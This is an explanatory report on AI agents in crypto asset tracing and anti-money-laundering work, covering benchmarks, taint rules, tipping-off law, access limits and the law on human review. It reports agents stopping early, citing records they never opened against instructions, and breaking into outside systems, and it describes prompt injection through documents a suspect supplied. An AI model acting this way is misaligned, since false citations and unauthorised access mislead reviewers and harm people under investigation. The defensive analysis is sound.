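As with an alert, the reviewer needs the log of the agent's queries to find what it missed, such as recipients it never looked up or pages it never opened. She can also add up the money. If 1,000 ether left the thief's first accounts and the listed destinations received 30, then 970 is unaccounted for, even if every entry on the list is correct.

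Agents can leave a search incomplete even when they have queries left. *ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026) divided the Bybit theft into tasks with between 20 and 107 transfers to find, and compared agents with simple tracing programs on 31 of them. Each task's query budget was large enough to find the complete answer. The best agent, which the researchers built around GPT-5.5, reached 75% recall and left more than half its budget unused. The coding agent Codex, using the same model, reached 47% and used a third of its budget.

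A breadth-first program, which checks every recipient at one step before moving on to the next, did better than any of the agents, with 88% recall. It keeps going until it finishes or runs out of queries, and it used 92% of its query budget. The agents' transcripts show that they stopped too soon in several ways. Codex declined to follow further payments with two thirds of its budget left because it judged that doing so would take too many queries, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, declared one task complete after 17 of 428 permitted queries.

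The best agent kept a list of open leads and had instructions to continue until it had exhausted them or spent its budget, but it still closed leads and submitted early. A list of leads therefore helps a reviewer only if it gives a reason she can check for closing each one. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how much more the agents would have found by continuing, but they report that the branches their agent never examined held a quarter of the transfers it was supposed to find.

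A quarter of the way through the budget, the best agent had found the evidence for 39% of the transfers, compared with 35% for whichever simple program was ahead on each task. An early lead matters when investigators are trying to freeze money before it moves again. It might make sense to have an agent follow the most promising leads first, then run a breadth-first program over whatever it skipped.

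Agents can retrieve a record and still not report it. In the BadgerDAO case, AMLAgent retrieved all 189 labelled transfers but submitted only six transfers. Only one of the six was correct, and it was the clue AMLAgent had started with. Fu and colleagues also ran four models on the Bybit case three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol retrieved slightly more of the labelled transfers than GPT-6 Astra, but submitted less than 5% of those it retrieved, compared with 52% for Astra. AMLAgent condenses its history when the history grows too long, and the researchers suggest keeping a separate, permanent record of evidence so that findings don't get lost.

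A citation in an agent's report doesn't prove that the agent read the record. Claude Code cited records it had never opened in 29 of its 31 ABF-Bench runs, despite an explicit instruction not to. Most of the transfers it reported were real, and counting them all would have raised its recall from 10% to 54%. It had usually seen a one-line entry in an account listing and may have filled in the rest from memory, because the Bybit theft was widely reported before the model's release.

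### Sweeping in unrelated transfers

The agent's judgment added almost nothing on ATO, a small theft from 2022. The agent achieved perfect recall by submitting 333 of the case's 334 records. Submitting all 334 without reading them would also have found all 51 labelled transfers, with a precision of 15.27% instead of 15.32%.

The agent did something similar with Bitpoint, submitting 648 transfers, of which only 49 were among the 52 that the researchers had labelled. Fu and colleagues don't explain why it included so many. One likely reason is that the agent treated any connection to the thief as relevant, and almost everything in a case file has some connection because the file consists largely of activity around the thief's accounts.

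A reviewer can catch this error by checking a random sample of transfers from the ATO list. In a sample of 20, she would expect about 17 to be unrelated to the laundering. If nobody checks, a lawyer who relies on the list may ask a court to freeze the account of someone who merely traded with the thief.

Fixed tracing rules also continue past the point where the evidence ends, often further than AI agents do. *CryptoFlowBench* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this over-expansion on 51 tracing tasks from 16 thefts. Five standard rules for following stolen funds scored between 0.63 and 0.67, while the researchers' own agent, ChainSleuth, scored 0.12 with the model Qwen3.6-27B.

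Giving ChainSleuth a scoring model as an extra tool helped it complete more of the paths but made it worse at stopping. Its over-expansion nearly doubled, to 0.22. He and colleagues suggest that the scores led the agent towards transfers that looked suspicious individually but didn't fit the case. ChainSleuth also did much worse when it had to work out the starting address itself. Its combined score for precision and recall was 0.73 on tasks with a known start and 0.38 on a separate set without one.

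### How far to trust the answer key

In all three tests, the researchers built both the test and the leading agent. A further problem with AMLBench is that its labels come partly from another tracing program.

The labels come from two earlier studies. FlowShield supplied the Bybit data. The other 23 cases all appear in a dataset that Lin, Wu and colleagues built for *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* (2023). They started from the thieves' known addresses and worked outwards, assuming that an account that receives money from a laundering account is usually a laundering account too, until the money reaches a service such as an exchange. Their program ignores small amounts and treats any address with more than 1,000 transactions as a service.

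Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a reliable list of laundering addresses to check this against. The exception was the Upbit theft, where the blockchain-browsing site Etherscan had flagged the hacker's accounts. In that case, the program's precision stayed above 90% for the first eight steps away from the theft. This is some evidence that it didn't flag too many innocent accounts, but it doesn't show how many laundering accounts the program missed or how well it did on the other thefts.

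An agent's answer may be right even when it differs from the labels. In the Lendf.Me case, AMLAgent saw but didn't submit 193 labelled transfers, 192 of which moved no money. In Vulcan Forged, it left out some payments because the stolen funds had mixed with other money and it couldn't confirm the connection. Both decisions lowered its recall, although a careful investigator might have made them too. But label errors can't explain its low recall in the Bybit case, which would still be about 2% at most even if half of those labels were wrong.

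Running each case only once is another weakness, because the same agent can produce quite different lists from the same clues. In a follow-up test, Fu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra three times on the small SpankChain theft. Two of the runs found the same 30 labelled transfers, but one listed 18 more unlabelled transfers than the other, so its precision was 57% rather than 86%. Scores for individual cases in the main test could have varied just as much. The Bybit finding is firmer, since none of the four models encountered more than about 2% of the labelled transfers on average.

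### When stolen and clean money mix

The payments that AMLAgent left out of the Vulcan Forged trace raise the question of how much of a payment counts as stolen when it comes from an account where stolen and clean money have mixed. More searching can't answer this, so someone has to decide using a rule, called a taint rule.

Suppose an account holds 60 in clean money, receives 40 in stolen money and then pays out 50. There are four common ways to treat the payment:

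| Taint rule | Stolen part of the 50 paid out | Stolen part of the 50 left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact taints everything ("poison") | 50 | 50 |
| Pro rata ("haircut") | 20 | 20 |
| First in, first out | 0 | 40 |
| Last in, first out | 40 | 0 |

Stolen money made up 40% of the balance, so under the pro rata rule it makes up 40% of the payment. Under first in, first out, the payment comes from the oldest money, which is the 60 in clean money. That more than covers the payment, so none of it counts as stolen. The poison rule treats both the payment and the remaining balance as entirely stolen, so a theft of 40 results in 100 of tainted money.

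The differences grow as the money moves. *Tendrils of Crime* (2019) applied the poison and pro rata rules to a couple of major bitcoin thefts from 2014 and found that by 2017, more than 90% of active wallets held some tainted money. The pro rata rule treats only a fraction of each wallet's balance as tainted, but a victim can hardly sue nearly every Bitcoin user for a small part of their balance. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) also finds the pro rata method less suitable for tracking because it marks so many transactions.

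The choice of rule is a legal question and depends on the country and the claim. The English first-in, first-out rule comes from Clayton's Case (1816). Courts have applied it mainly where the money of several innocent people has mixed in a running bank account, and they depart from it if the result would be impractical or unfair. If the clean 60 belonged to the thief, English courts can instead follow Re Hallett's Estate (1880) and presume that he spent his own money first, so the victim's 40 would still be in the account. In 1986, the Ontario Court of Appeal rejected first in, first out for a mixed trust account and divided the money pro rata.

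Sometimes the claimant doesn't need to trace the particular money. Under US civil forfeiture law, the government can take identical funds from the same bank account if it brings the case within a year of the offence.

An agent can establish the amounts and the order in which they moved, and calculate the result under every rule, but the ledger doesn't record which rule is correct. The agent may also lack information on who owned the clean 60, which can determine the rule. ABF-Bench handles this by specifying in each task how to divide mixed funds, and its answer key stops following a balance once outside money arrives.

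AMLAgent's instructions don't mention a taint rule, so it applies an unstated one whenever it includes or excludes a mixed payment. A lawyer who receives such a trace needs to know which rule the agent applied at each mixed account. Ideally, the trace would also show the amounts under each rule that might apply, since the choice of rule could determine whether there is anything to claim from a particular recipient.

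### From an address to a person

A blockchain trace ends at an address, but a lawsuit requires an identified owner. Finding that owner, known as attribution, usually starts with grouping addresses that seem to belong to the same person. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) studies the best-known method for Bitcoin. When one transaction spends coins from several addresses, the method assumes that one person controls them all, because spending from an address requires its private key. An investigator who identifies the owner of one address can then attribute the whole group to that owner.

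This assumption fails when several people sign the same transaction, as some do deliberately for privacy. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) describes the same weakness on Cardano, where some software can build transactions that carry several users' signatures. The resulting false links probably explain the "superclusters" the study found, in which the method appears to have merged many separate owners into one. A single false link does disproportionate damage because it merges two entire groups.

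Another way to group a payer's addresses is to identify the change from a payment. A Bitcoin payment usually spends a coin whole and sends the remainder back to the payer at a new address. If investigators can tell which output is the change, they can add that address to the payer's group. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested many rules of thumb for this on transactions whose change output was known. None found more than 47% of the change outputs. The rules also produced false positives, which would add a wrong address to the group, at rates from 0.1% to 12.9%. One common rule, which looks for an output smaller than any of the coins spent, had a false positive rate of 2.6%.

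Comparable error rates are hard to find for the labels that name these groups. Labels have many sources, including public website tags, test purchases and court documents, and they can go out of date. An exchange may stop using an address, or a service may change hands, while the old label stays in the database. Lin and colleagues used a library of more than 260,000 labels collected by automated software, so checking each one by hand would have been impractical. An agent that looks up an address in such a library gets a name, but may not be told who assigned it or when.

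Exchanges cause a different problem because they pool their customers' money. A thief deposits stolen ether at an address the exchange created for him, and the exchange then sweeps it into a shared wallet that pays out to thousands of other customers. The ledger shows an unbroken chain of transfers from the theft to those customers, but their withdrawals are unrelated to the thief's deposit, so the trace should stop at the deposit.

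Recognising where to stop tracing is one of the few tasks at which agents clearly beat simple programs. ABF-Bench includes exchanges and similar services that the task doesn't identify, so the solver has to recognise them from their behaviour and stop there. Yu and colleagues' agent stopped correctly at 89% of those it reached and examined, while the simple programs never did. The breadth-first program went on to report 367 transfers beyond these services. All were real transfers, so a reviewer who checked only whether each one existed would have approved them.

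Mixers are designed to hide where money goes. They pool deposits from many users and let them withdraw to new addresses, so the ledger shows the thief's deposits but not which withdrawals are his. After the 2022 theft from the exchange LCX, the hacker converted the stolen tokens into ether and sent it all to the mixer Tornado Cash within about a day. AMLAgent traced this case with 100% precision and 87% recall, but the trace was of limited use for recovering the money because it ended at the mixer.

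If the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, investigators can ask for the account holder's name. In the Basel Institute on Governance's *Smarter blockchain investigations*, Vincent Danjean, who heads an INTERPOL technology laboratory, describes this as the typical route. More exchanges should be able to answer such requests as countries adopt the Travel Rule, which requires firms to pass on the names of the sender and recipient with a crypto transfer. According to Financier Worldwide's panel, 85 of 117 jurisdictions have adopted it or are doing so. Danjean wants investigators to still be able to verify an automated trace by hand.

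The name in the exchange's file may still be the wrong one. Criminals pay other people to open accounts for them, and they can now use AI to fabricate identity documents. Before anyone freezes assets or accuses the account holder, an investigator has to find out whether that person controlled the account when the stolen money arrived.

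## Disclosure, unauthorised access and planted evidence

An AI agent can do harm while it is still investigating. If it emails a suspect about a payment, the suspect may move the money within hours, and correcting the final report won't recover it. The agent can also break the law by entering a system without authorisation, or reach a false conclusion by relying on documents the suspect wrote. To prevent this, people have to approve certain steps in advance and limit what the agent can do.

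Written instructions do not reliably restrict what an agent does. In ABF-Bench, Claude Code kept citing records it had never opened, although its instructions forbade this. If an agent must never email customers, it is safer for the bank not to give it an email tool.

### What banks have to keep secret

Under the US rule in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents may not disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists. "Agent" here means a person or company acting for the bank, so the rule may cover a vendor that runs an AI agent but not the software itself. Unauthorised disclosure can lead to civil penalties and criminal sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FinCEN* (2026).

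In Britain, tipping off carries up to two years in prison. The offence applies to information that someone received through a regulated business, such as a bank or a law firm handling a property sale. It covers a report as soon as an employee makes it to the firm's own reporting officer, so the duty of secrecy can begin before anything reaches the authorities.

In the EU, Article 39 of the 2015 anti-money-laundering directive also bars a firm, such as a bank, from telling a customer that it is examining possible money laundering, even if it never files a report. A regulation with similar wording replaces this rule in July 2027.

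| | What the bank must keep secret | Must harm be likely? | Which group companies abroad may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | A SAR and anything that would reveal one | No | A foreign head office or controlling company, but generally not other staff abroad |
| UK | A report or a money-laundering investigation | Yes, to an investigation | Financial firms in the EEA or in countries with equivalent rules |
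| EU | A report or an analysis, including one that may follow | No | Financial firms in the EU, and foreign branches and subsidiaries that follow the group's rules |

In *R v William Osmond* (2026), the Court of Appeal upheld a London solicitor's conviction for tipping off. In June 2018 the Serious Fraud Office told him that it was looking into £4 million his client had lent towards a house in Mayfair. He phoned the client the next day and flew to Malta to see him the following week. Prosecutors had to show that the disclosure was likely to harm the investigation when he made it, but did not have to show that it did. The client already knew about a wider, well-publicised investigation into a mining company, but not that the house purchase was part of it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's question about a particular payment could reveal something new even to a customer who knows the police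 are interested in him.

The law firm Burges Salmon takes a stricter view of the offence in *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence*, writing that it requires no intent or recklessness and that "nothing more is required" than disclosing information from regulated business in a way that is likely to cause harm. But the judgment quotes a section of the Act under which a person commits no offence if they neither know nor suspect that the disclosure is likely to prejudice the investigation. Software can't know or suspect anything in the legal sense, so an agent could ruin an investigation by sending a revealing email that no employee foresaw, without anyone having committed the offence. The threat of prosecution is therefore a poor substitute for checking an agent's emails before they are sent.

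### Questions that reveal an investigation

In the US, an agent investigating the garden centre owner's cash deposits can probably ask him where the money came from. Banks had complained that they didn't know what they could tell customers about suspected fraud. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC responded with the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, which leaves the law unchanged but gives examples of communications that would not typically reveal a SAR. A bank can ask about the purpose of a transaction, the source of funds, or who sent or received a transfer. It can also tell a customer that it is delaying a payment or closing an account because of suspected fraud.

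The agencies accept that someone familiar with SARs might guess from such facts that the bank had filed one, but the facts alone don't break the rule. The agent must not add that it needs the answer for a SAR. It also must not reassure the owner that the bank hasn't filed one, which an agent trying to be helpful and honest could easily do. In FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025), the ban extends to revealing that no SAR exists, because if banks could say so whenever it was true, their silence in other cases would reveal that one did.

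Asking the owner about the deposits can be lawful but unwise, because if he is laundering money, the question gives him time to empty the account or prepare a false explanation. The American agencies address what a bank may say, which leaves the timing to the investigator. In the UK, timing can affect whether a disclosure is lawful, because the offence depends on likely harm to an investigation.

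A person should approve the exact wording, recipient and timing of any message that an investigating agent wants to send outside the bank. The bank can enforce this by letting the agent draft messages but not send them. For routine matters, such as telling a customer that a payment is delayed, the bank can approve a few fixed sentences in advance. Approval won't prevent disclosure if the approver sees only a polite question and doesn't know that police are about to freeze the account. It also doesn't cover the bank's other agents. A customer-service chatbot that can read case notes might reveal the investigation when explaining a delay, so the bank should block its access to those notes.

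Questions to third parties carry similar risks. An agent may want to ask another bank about the person who received a payment. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from liability when they share information under certain conditions, and FinCEN now accepts a suspicion of fraud as sufficient grounds for sharing, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. This protection doesn't entitle the bank to reveal a SAR, and it doesn't cover an email to a shop or private individual who received the money and who may be a friend of the suspect.

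An agent can also reveal an investigation without writing to anyone. A website records its visitors' network addresses, so a suspect who runs a small company site may notice a visit from a bank or a law firm. Some social networks show members who has viewed their profile. Commercial databases and search services also log queries, and an agent may enter a full sentence explaining why it is searching, where a person would type only a name. A single query rarely reaches the suspect, but a leak of the logs could expose hundreds of investigations.

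Approving each query would be impractical when agents run thousands of them. A person can instead approve the sources in advance, after checking what they log and whom they notify, and require separate approval before the agent opens a website that the suspect controls. The bank can also remove the reason for the search from the query and route it through a service that hides the bank's identity. An approved source will still receive the suspect's name, even if the agent has read-only access, because the agent has to send a query to read the result.

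### Sharing reports with staff abroad

Large banks may want staff in another country to check an agent's work, but American law generally bans showing them suspicious activity reports (SARs). FinCEN's *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026) would let staff outside the United States continue to do some anti-money-laundering work but would keep this ban. The consultancy BDO still lists the rule as a proposal and gives June 2026 as the close of comments.

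Congress tried to loosen the ban with a law passed at the start of 2021, which told the Treasury to set up a pilot programme letting banks share SARs with their foreign branches, subsidiaries and affiliates, generally excluding those in China and Russia. FinCEN proposed the pilot in January 2022, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the government listed it as withdrawn as of April 2025.

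A bank can share the facts behind a SAR more freely than the SAR itself. FinCEN's 2025 guidance lists transaction records, customer information, monitoring alerts and adverse-media research among the material a bank can typically send abroad. It includes analysis only if that analysis has no bearing on the decision to file, for example because it gives no opinion on whether the activity is suspicious. The list isn't exhaustive, so the guidance doesn't settle every case.

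An AI agent's report usually mixes facts with opinion. A bank could share "the owner made twelve deposits just under $10,000" with a colleague abroad, but "he appears to be avoiding the reporting threshold, and the bank should file" goes beyond what FinCEN lists as shareable. If the bank removed the second statement, the foreign reviewers could check the agent's facts but not its judgment, and errors of judgment caused most of the wrong decisions in Bretton's test.

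Someone who knows the confidentiality rules should approve what an agent may send to staff or systems in another country. SARs and filing decisions should also be stored separately, and the software should refuse requests for them from users abroad. The separation has to cover the agent's memory too, because a system that stores past narratives, as Co-Investigator AI does, could repeat part of a SAR to a foreign colleague who asked an innocent question. Separate storage will also fail if an investigator has copied a SAR's conclusion into an ordinary case note.

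FinCEN's guidance does not cover other privacy laws, American or foreign, so a transfer that complies with the SAR rules may still be unlawful under those laws.

### Access without permission

An agent that traces assets will sometimes find a way into records it has no right to read. Suppose an insolvency officer gives it the emails of a bankrupt company, and one of them contains the password to a director's personal bank account. The officer is usually allowed to read the company's emails. An agent whose only goal is to find the director's money has an obvious reason to use the password, but doing so would probably be a crime under the UK's Computer Misuse Act or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

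Pretending to be someone else can also be illegal. The US Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act prohibits obtaining a bank customer's information under false pretences, with some exceptions. In the UK, it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it, subject to several defences. An agent might come close to violating these laws without an obvious break-in, for example by writing to a company while posing as a customer who has lost his account details.

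Under the EU's data protection law, an investigator needs a legal basis for collecting personal data, even if it is public, and should collect only what the purpose requires. A human investigator who suspects that a company's director is a front for a friend will probably look up a few of the director's friends, but an agent could copy and keep the profiles of several hundred.

The country where records are held may have stricter rules than the investigator's own. In Switzerland, for example, gathering evidence for a foreign court without permission can be a crime. Under the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, police can read public data stored in another member country, but they need consent from someone entitled to disclose private data before accessing it directly. Otherwise they generally have to ask that country for help. If an agent ignores these rules, the country may refuse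 to cooperate, and a court may exclude what the agent found.

The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that agents from several AI laboratories had entered outside systems without authorisation during tests that year. These included OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations by its models during misconfigured tests.

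Before an agent logs in to a new system, creates an account or contacts anyone under another identity, a person should check that it has the legal right to do so. A person should also check this before the agent collects personal data in a new country, and may need advice from a local lawyer. The agent should have its own account for each source, with access only to the records the case requires, and should not be able to use passwords it finds.

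Read-only access stops the agent from deleting a record or making a payment, but the agent can still read something it has no right to see. A list of approved sources keeps it away from unknown systems, but some material on an approved site may still be unlawful to use. For example, a commercial database may contain stolen records. The list also won't help if the agent can exploit a flaw in the software that enforces it.

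### Documents the suspect wrote

Suspects supply much of the evidence in their own cases. They write the invoices, contracts and explanations that a bank requests, as well as the notes attached to their payments. A reviewer may never learn that an agent relied on a forgery. If the agent cites a forged invoice to explain a $40,000 transfer, the link to the invoice will work and the amounts will match.

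AI makes such paperwork easier to produce. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, describes several possible schemes in *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025). Criminals could generate fake invoices for professional services to make a series of transfers look like ordinary business. They could also invent a whole supplier, with a website, a product catalogue, shipping documents and emails between employees who don't exist. FATF warns that generated documents can hinder asset tracing by hiding where money came from, and can make the money harder to freeze. It presents the schemes as scenarios, though it says several draw on real cases, and it doesn't measure how often they occur.

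In an actual case reported by FATF, a bank noticed transfers of unusual size and timing and asked a company for photographs of its premises. Image-analysis software found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from another customer, whom the bank had already classed as high risk. An agent with access only to the company's own file could not have made that comparison, and the photographs might have looked convincing. Restricting access to one case therefore reduces the risk of disclosure but makes this kind of forgery harder to detect.

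A document can also contain text meant to instruct the agent that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the document as text, and it can't always distinguish the two. A planted sentence might lead it to ignore some payments, recommend closing an alert or send information to someone outside the bank. A reviewer who reads only the final report wouldn't see the sentence that caused the recommendation.

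Zou, Lin and colleagues tested how well agents resist such attacks in a public competition, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents across 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, about one in 30, made an agent break its rules, for example by accessing data without authorisation or taking an illicit financial action. The rate for attacks planted in bank documents could be quite different, because some participants attacked through a chat and newer models may resist better. But even a small failure rate matters to a bank that handles millions of documents, especially since the people it is looking for have the strongest motive to attack.

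The main technical safeguard is to separate customer documents from the agent's instructions. One model reads the document but has no tools, and it can return only fixed fields such as the date, the amount and the supplier's name. A second model, which can search records and draft the report, receives those fields but never the document, so a sentence planted in the document cannot reach it directly. Some risk remains if the first model can also return a free-text summary, since the planted sentence might survive in it. The separation also does not protect against ordinary forgery, because a false amount would still reach the second model.

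A person should approve the decision before an agent closes an alert because of a document the customer supplied. If the payment is large or unusual, that person should seek confirmation from a source the customer doesn't control, such as a tax record, a customs record or the supplier. If the suspect invented the supplier, the phone number on the invoice may be his own, so the investigator should get contact details elsewhere. A genuine supplier may tell the customer about the call, so someone should weigh the risk of disclosure before anyone calls.

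## Decisions the law leaves to a person

A bank has good reasons to have a person approve an agent's emails, logins and closed alerts, but the law requires few of these approvals. Anti-money-laundering rules mostly set out what a bank must achieve and who is responsible for failures. The few rules that expressly require a human decision mainly protect customers whom a bank turns away.

| Decision | EU, from July 2027 | UK | US |
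|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | No express need for a person, but the bank must record its assessment | No express need for a person | No express need for a person |
| Report a suspicion | A named compliance officer sends the report | A named officer decides | The bank decides and chooses who does it |
| Refuse or end a customer relationship | Needs "meaningful human intervention" | An individual can generally demand human review of a fully automated decision | No express need for a person under the anti-money-laundering rules |

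### Decisions about customers in the EU

The most specific rule is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) lets banks make decisions using AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to:

- start, refuse or end a business relationship with a customer
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside a continuing relationship
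- increase or decrease due diligence, the checks a bank makes on who its customer is and where the money comes from

Suppose an agent is reviewing the garden centre owner's cash deposits. Article 76(5) requires a person to intervene if the agent recommends checking him more closely or closing his account, but not if it closes the alert, reports him to the FIU or holds up a payment from his existing account.

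The list leaves out closed alerts, although a wrongly closed alert is the mistake a bank is least likely to discover. Article 76 belongs to the Regulation's chapter on data protection, and its safeguards protect the customer. Customers, including those laundering money, have no reason to object when the agent closes an alert about them.

The list covers approvals as well as refusals, which could be difficult for online banks that open accounts automatically. The wording doesn't settle whether a person must act before each decision takes effect or whether a later check is enough. A bank that opens thousands of accounts a day will prefer the second reading, but it is hard to see how a person has intervened in a decision nobody reviewed.

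Article 76(5) also limits the data that AI systems may use for these decisions to what the bank obtained through its due diligence. That includes the customer's transactions, because due diligence covers continuous monitoring. Read literally, the limit excludes a tip from another bank in an information-sharing partnership, because a different chapter covers those partnerships. An agent with access to everything in the case file might therefore use data that the bank is not allowed to give it.

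The customer can ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except for a report of suspicion. If the bank closes the garden centre owner's account partly because it has reported him, it has to explain the closure without revealing the report, because revealing it would be tipping off. He may then be unable to challenge the real reason. Under another route described in the Regulation's preamble, he can ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank handled his data lawfully. The authority can tell him that it has made the necessary checks and whether the processing was lawful, without showing him the file.

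### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

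Article 22 protects only individuals, whereas Article 76(5) also protects companies that are customers. But Article 22 has no fixed list of decisions, so it could cover freezing someone's only bank account if that affects him significantly, even though Article 76(5) doesn't mention freezing. Article 22 probably doesn't cover a report of suspicion by itself, because the report only passes information to the FIU, but the argument for covering it is stronger if the bank also holds up the person's money. The preamble to the 2024 Regulation says that banks should be able to use automated decisions as Article 22 allows, with the new safeguards added to the existing ones.

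Article 22 may still apply to a bank's decision even if an employee takes the last step. *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

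The ruling could apply to a company that sells customer risk scores to banks, or to an agent whose recommendations employees nearly always follow. The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". If employees accept 99% of an agent's recommendations to close accounts, they may be approving them without thinking, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. The bank would need other evidence to show which, such as what the employees read before they agreed.

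SCHUFA involved two separate companies, and the court was concerned that the customer would otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either. The lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would have no duty to explain it. This concern applies less to a bank that runs its own agent and holds all the records, but the bank still has to show that a person took part in the decision.

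In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about her. A mathematical formula isn't enough, and neither is a description of every step if she can't understand it. This gives banks a reason to keep the facts that led to an account closure separate from the agent's long notes, which may be neither intelligible nor safe to disclose.

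### When human intervention is meaningful

The 2024 Regulation doesn't define "meaningful", but it gives the purpose of the intervention, which is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. These are separate questions, so a reviewer has to check more than the figures. It may be accurate that the garden centre owner paid in $9,500 in cash twelve times, but closing his account may still be inappropriate if he does the same every spring.

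The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions require human review to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner similarly advises reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely.

Dutch courts applied this to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that employees in its risk team had made the decisions, and a district court accepted that argument in 2021. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling for most of the drivers, finding that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken personally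 with the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

The Uber case is close to what banks do, because the drivers lost their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber had to prove that its employees had played a substantive part, and a signature wasn't enough. A bank that wants to rely on its reviewers should therefore be able to show who they were, what they could see, and whether they had ever overruled the agent.

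The rules on tipping off make the requirement to hear the customer harder to apply here. A bank that can't talk openly to the customer has more reason to look for an innocent explanation in its own records.

None of these sources sets a minimum time per case or a minimum rate of disagreement. A reviewer who regularly overturns decisions can still be careless, and a long review time may only reflect waiting for pages to load. But an arrangement in which the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, has no access to the account history and needs a manager's permission to disagree would be difficult to defend under any reading, because she would lack both the data and the authority that the guidelines require.

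The UK put a version of the test into statute in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act is more permissive than the EU's Article 22 because it allows most significant automated decisions as long as the person can learn of the decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. It keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. A British bank may therefore have more freedom to let an agent decide first and bring in a person when the customer objects, although this safeguard depends on the customer knowing enough to object.

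### Why the AI Act adds little for banks

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and for the most part these duties don't cover agents that review alerts. They include human oversight by people who understand the system's limits, can override it and are aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Applied to these agents, the duties would go well beyond Article 76(5).

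The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. An agent that only looks for money laundering doesn't need the exception, because it doesn't assess creditworthiness. But the system could become high-risk if a bank used the agent's conclusions in lending decisions.

FIUs are partly exempt from the Act's high-risk rules. The Act classes some police uses of AI as high-risk, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence or profiling suspects during an investigation. According to its preamble, systems meant for FIUs' administrative work of analysing information under anti-money-laundering law are not high-risk. The same tracing software could therefore fall under the high-risk rules when detectives use it to profile a suspect but not when an FIU uses it to analyse reports.

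The Act also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. An alert based on actual payments should normally fall outside the ban, but a score based only on someone's nationality and age might fall within it.

The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties for the uses on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). For most banks, Article 76(5) will therefore apply first and matter more.

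### A bank that defended its use of AI

The Dutch online bank bunq went to court to defend automated customer checks. The central bank, DNB, had objected to how bunq established the purpose of its customers' accounts and monitored them. DNB expected the bank to ask customers for more information at the start, but bunq argued that it could learn more by using data analysis and AI to examine what they did.

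In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled largely in bunq's favour on this point. Dutch law set the result a bank must achieve but left it some freedom over the method, and DNB hadn't shown that bunq's method fell short. But the tribunal agreed with DNB that bunq had done too little to establish where the money of some politically exposed customers came from. These are people in prominent public positions, who carry a higher risk of corruption.

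The bunq ruling supports a bank that wants to replace a standard questionnaire with something better. The tribunal was not asked to decide whether a bank can do without human reviewers. The case also concerned older technology than today's AI agents, under rules that the EU Regulation will replace in 2027. A bank that relied on the ruling to close accounts automatically after that date would still have to satisfy Article 76(5).

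In 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for failing to follow up properly on signs of possible money laundering in its customers' transactions. The fine is compatible with the outcome of the 2022 dispute, which was mostly about an earlier stage of the process. A court may accept how a bank detects risk, but the regulator may still penalise how it handles the resulting alerts.

### Who answers for a suspicion report in the EU

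Filing a report isn't on the list in Article 76(5), but EU law also assigns it to a person. Every bank's management must appoint a compliance officer who is senior enough to do the job and is responsible for reporting suspicious transactions. Article 69(6) requires this officer to transmit the reports to the FIU. The bank must protect her from retaliation, keep its commercial interests from influencing her decisions, and notify its supervisor if it removes her.

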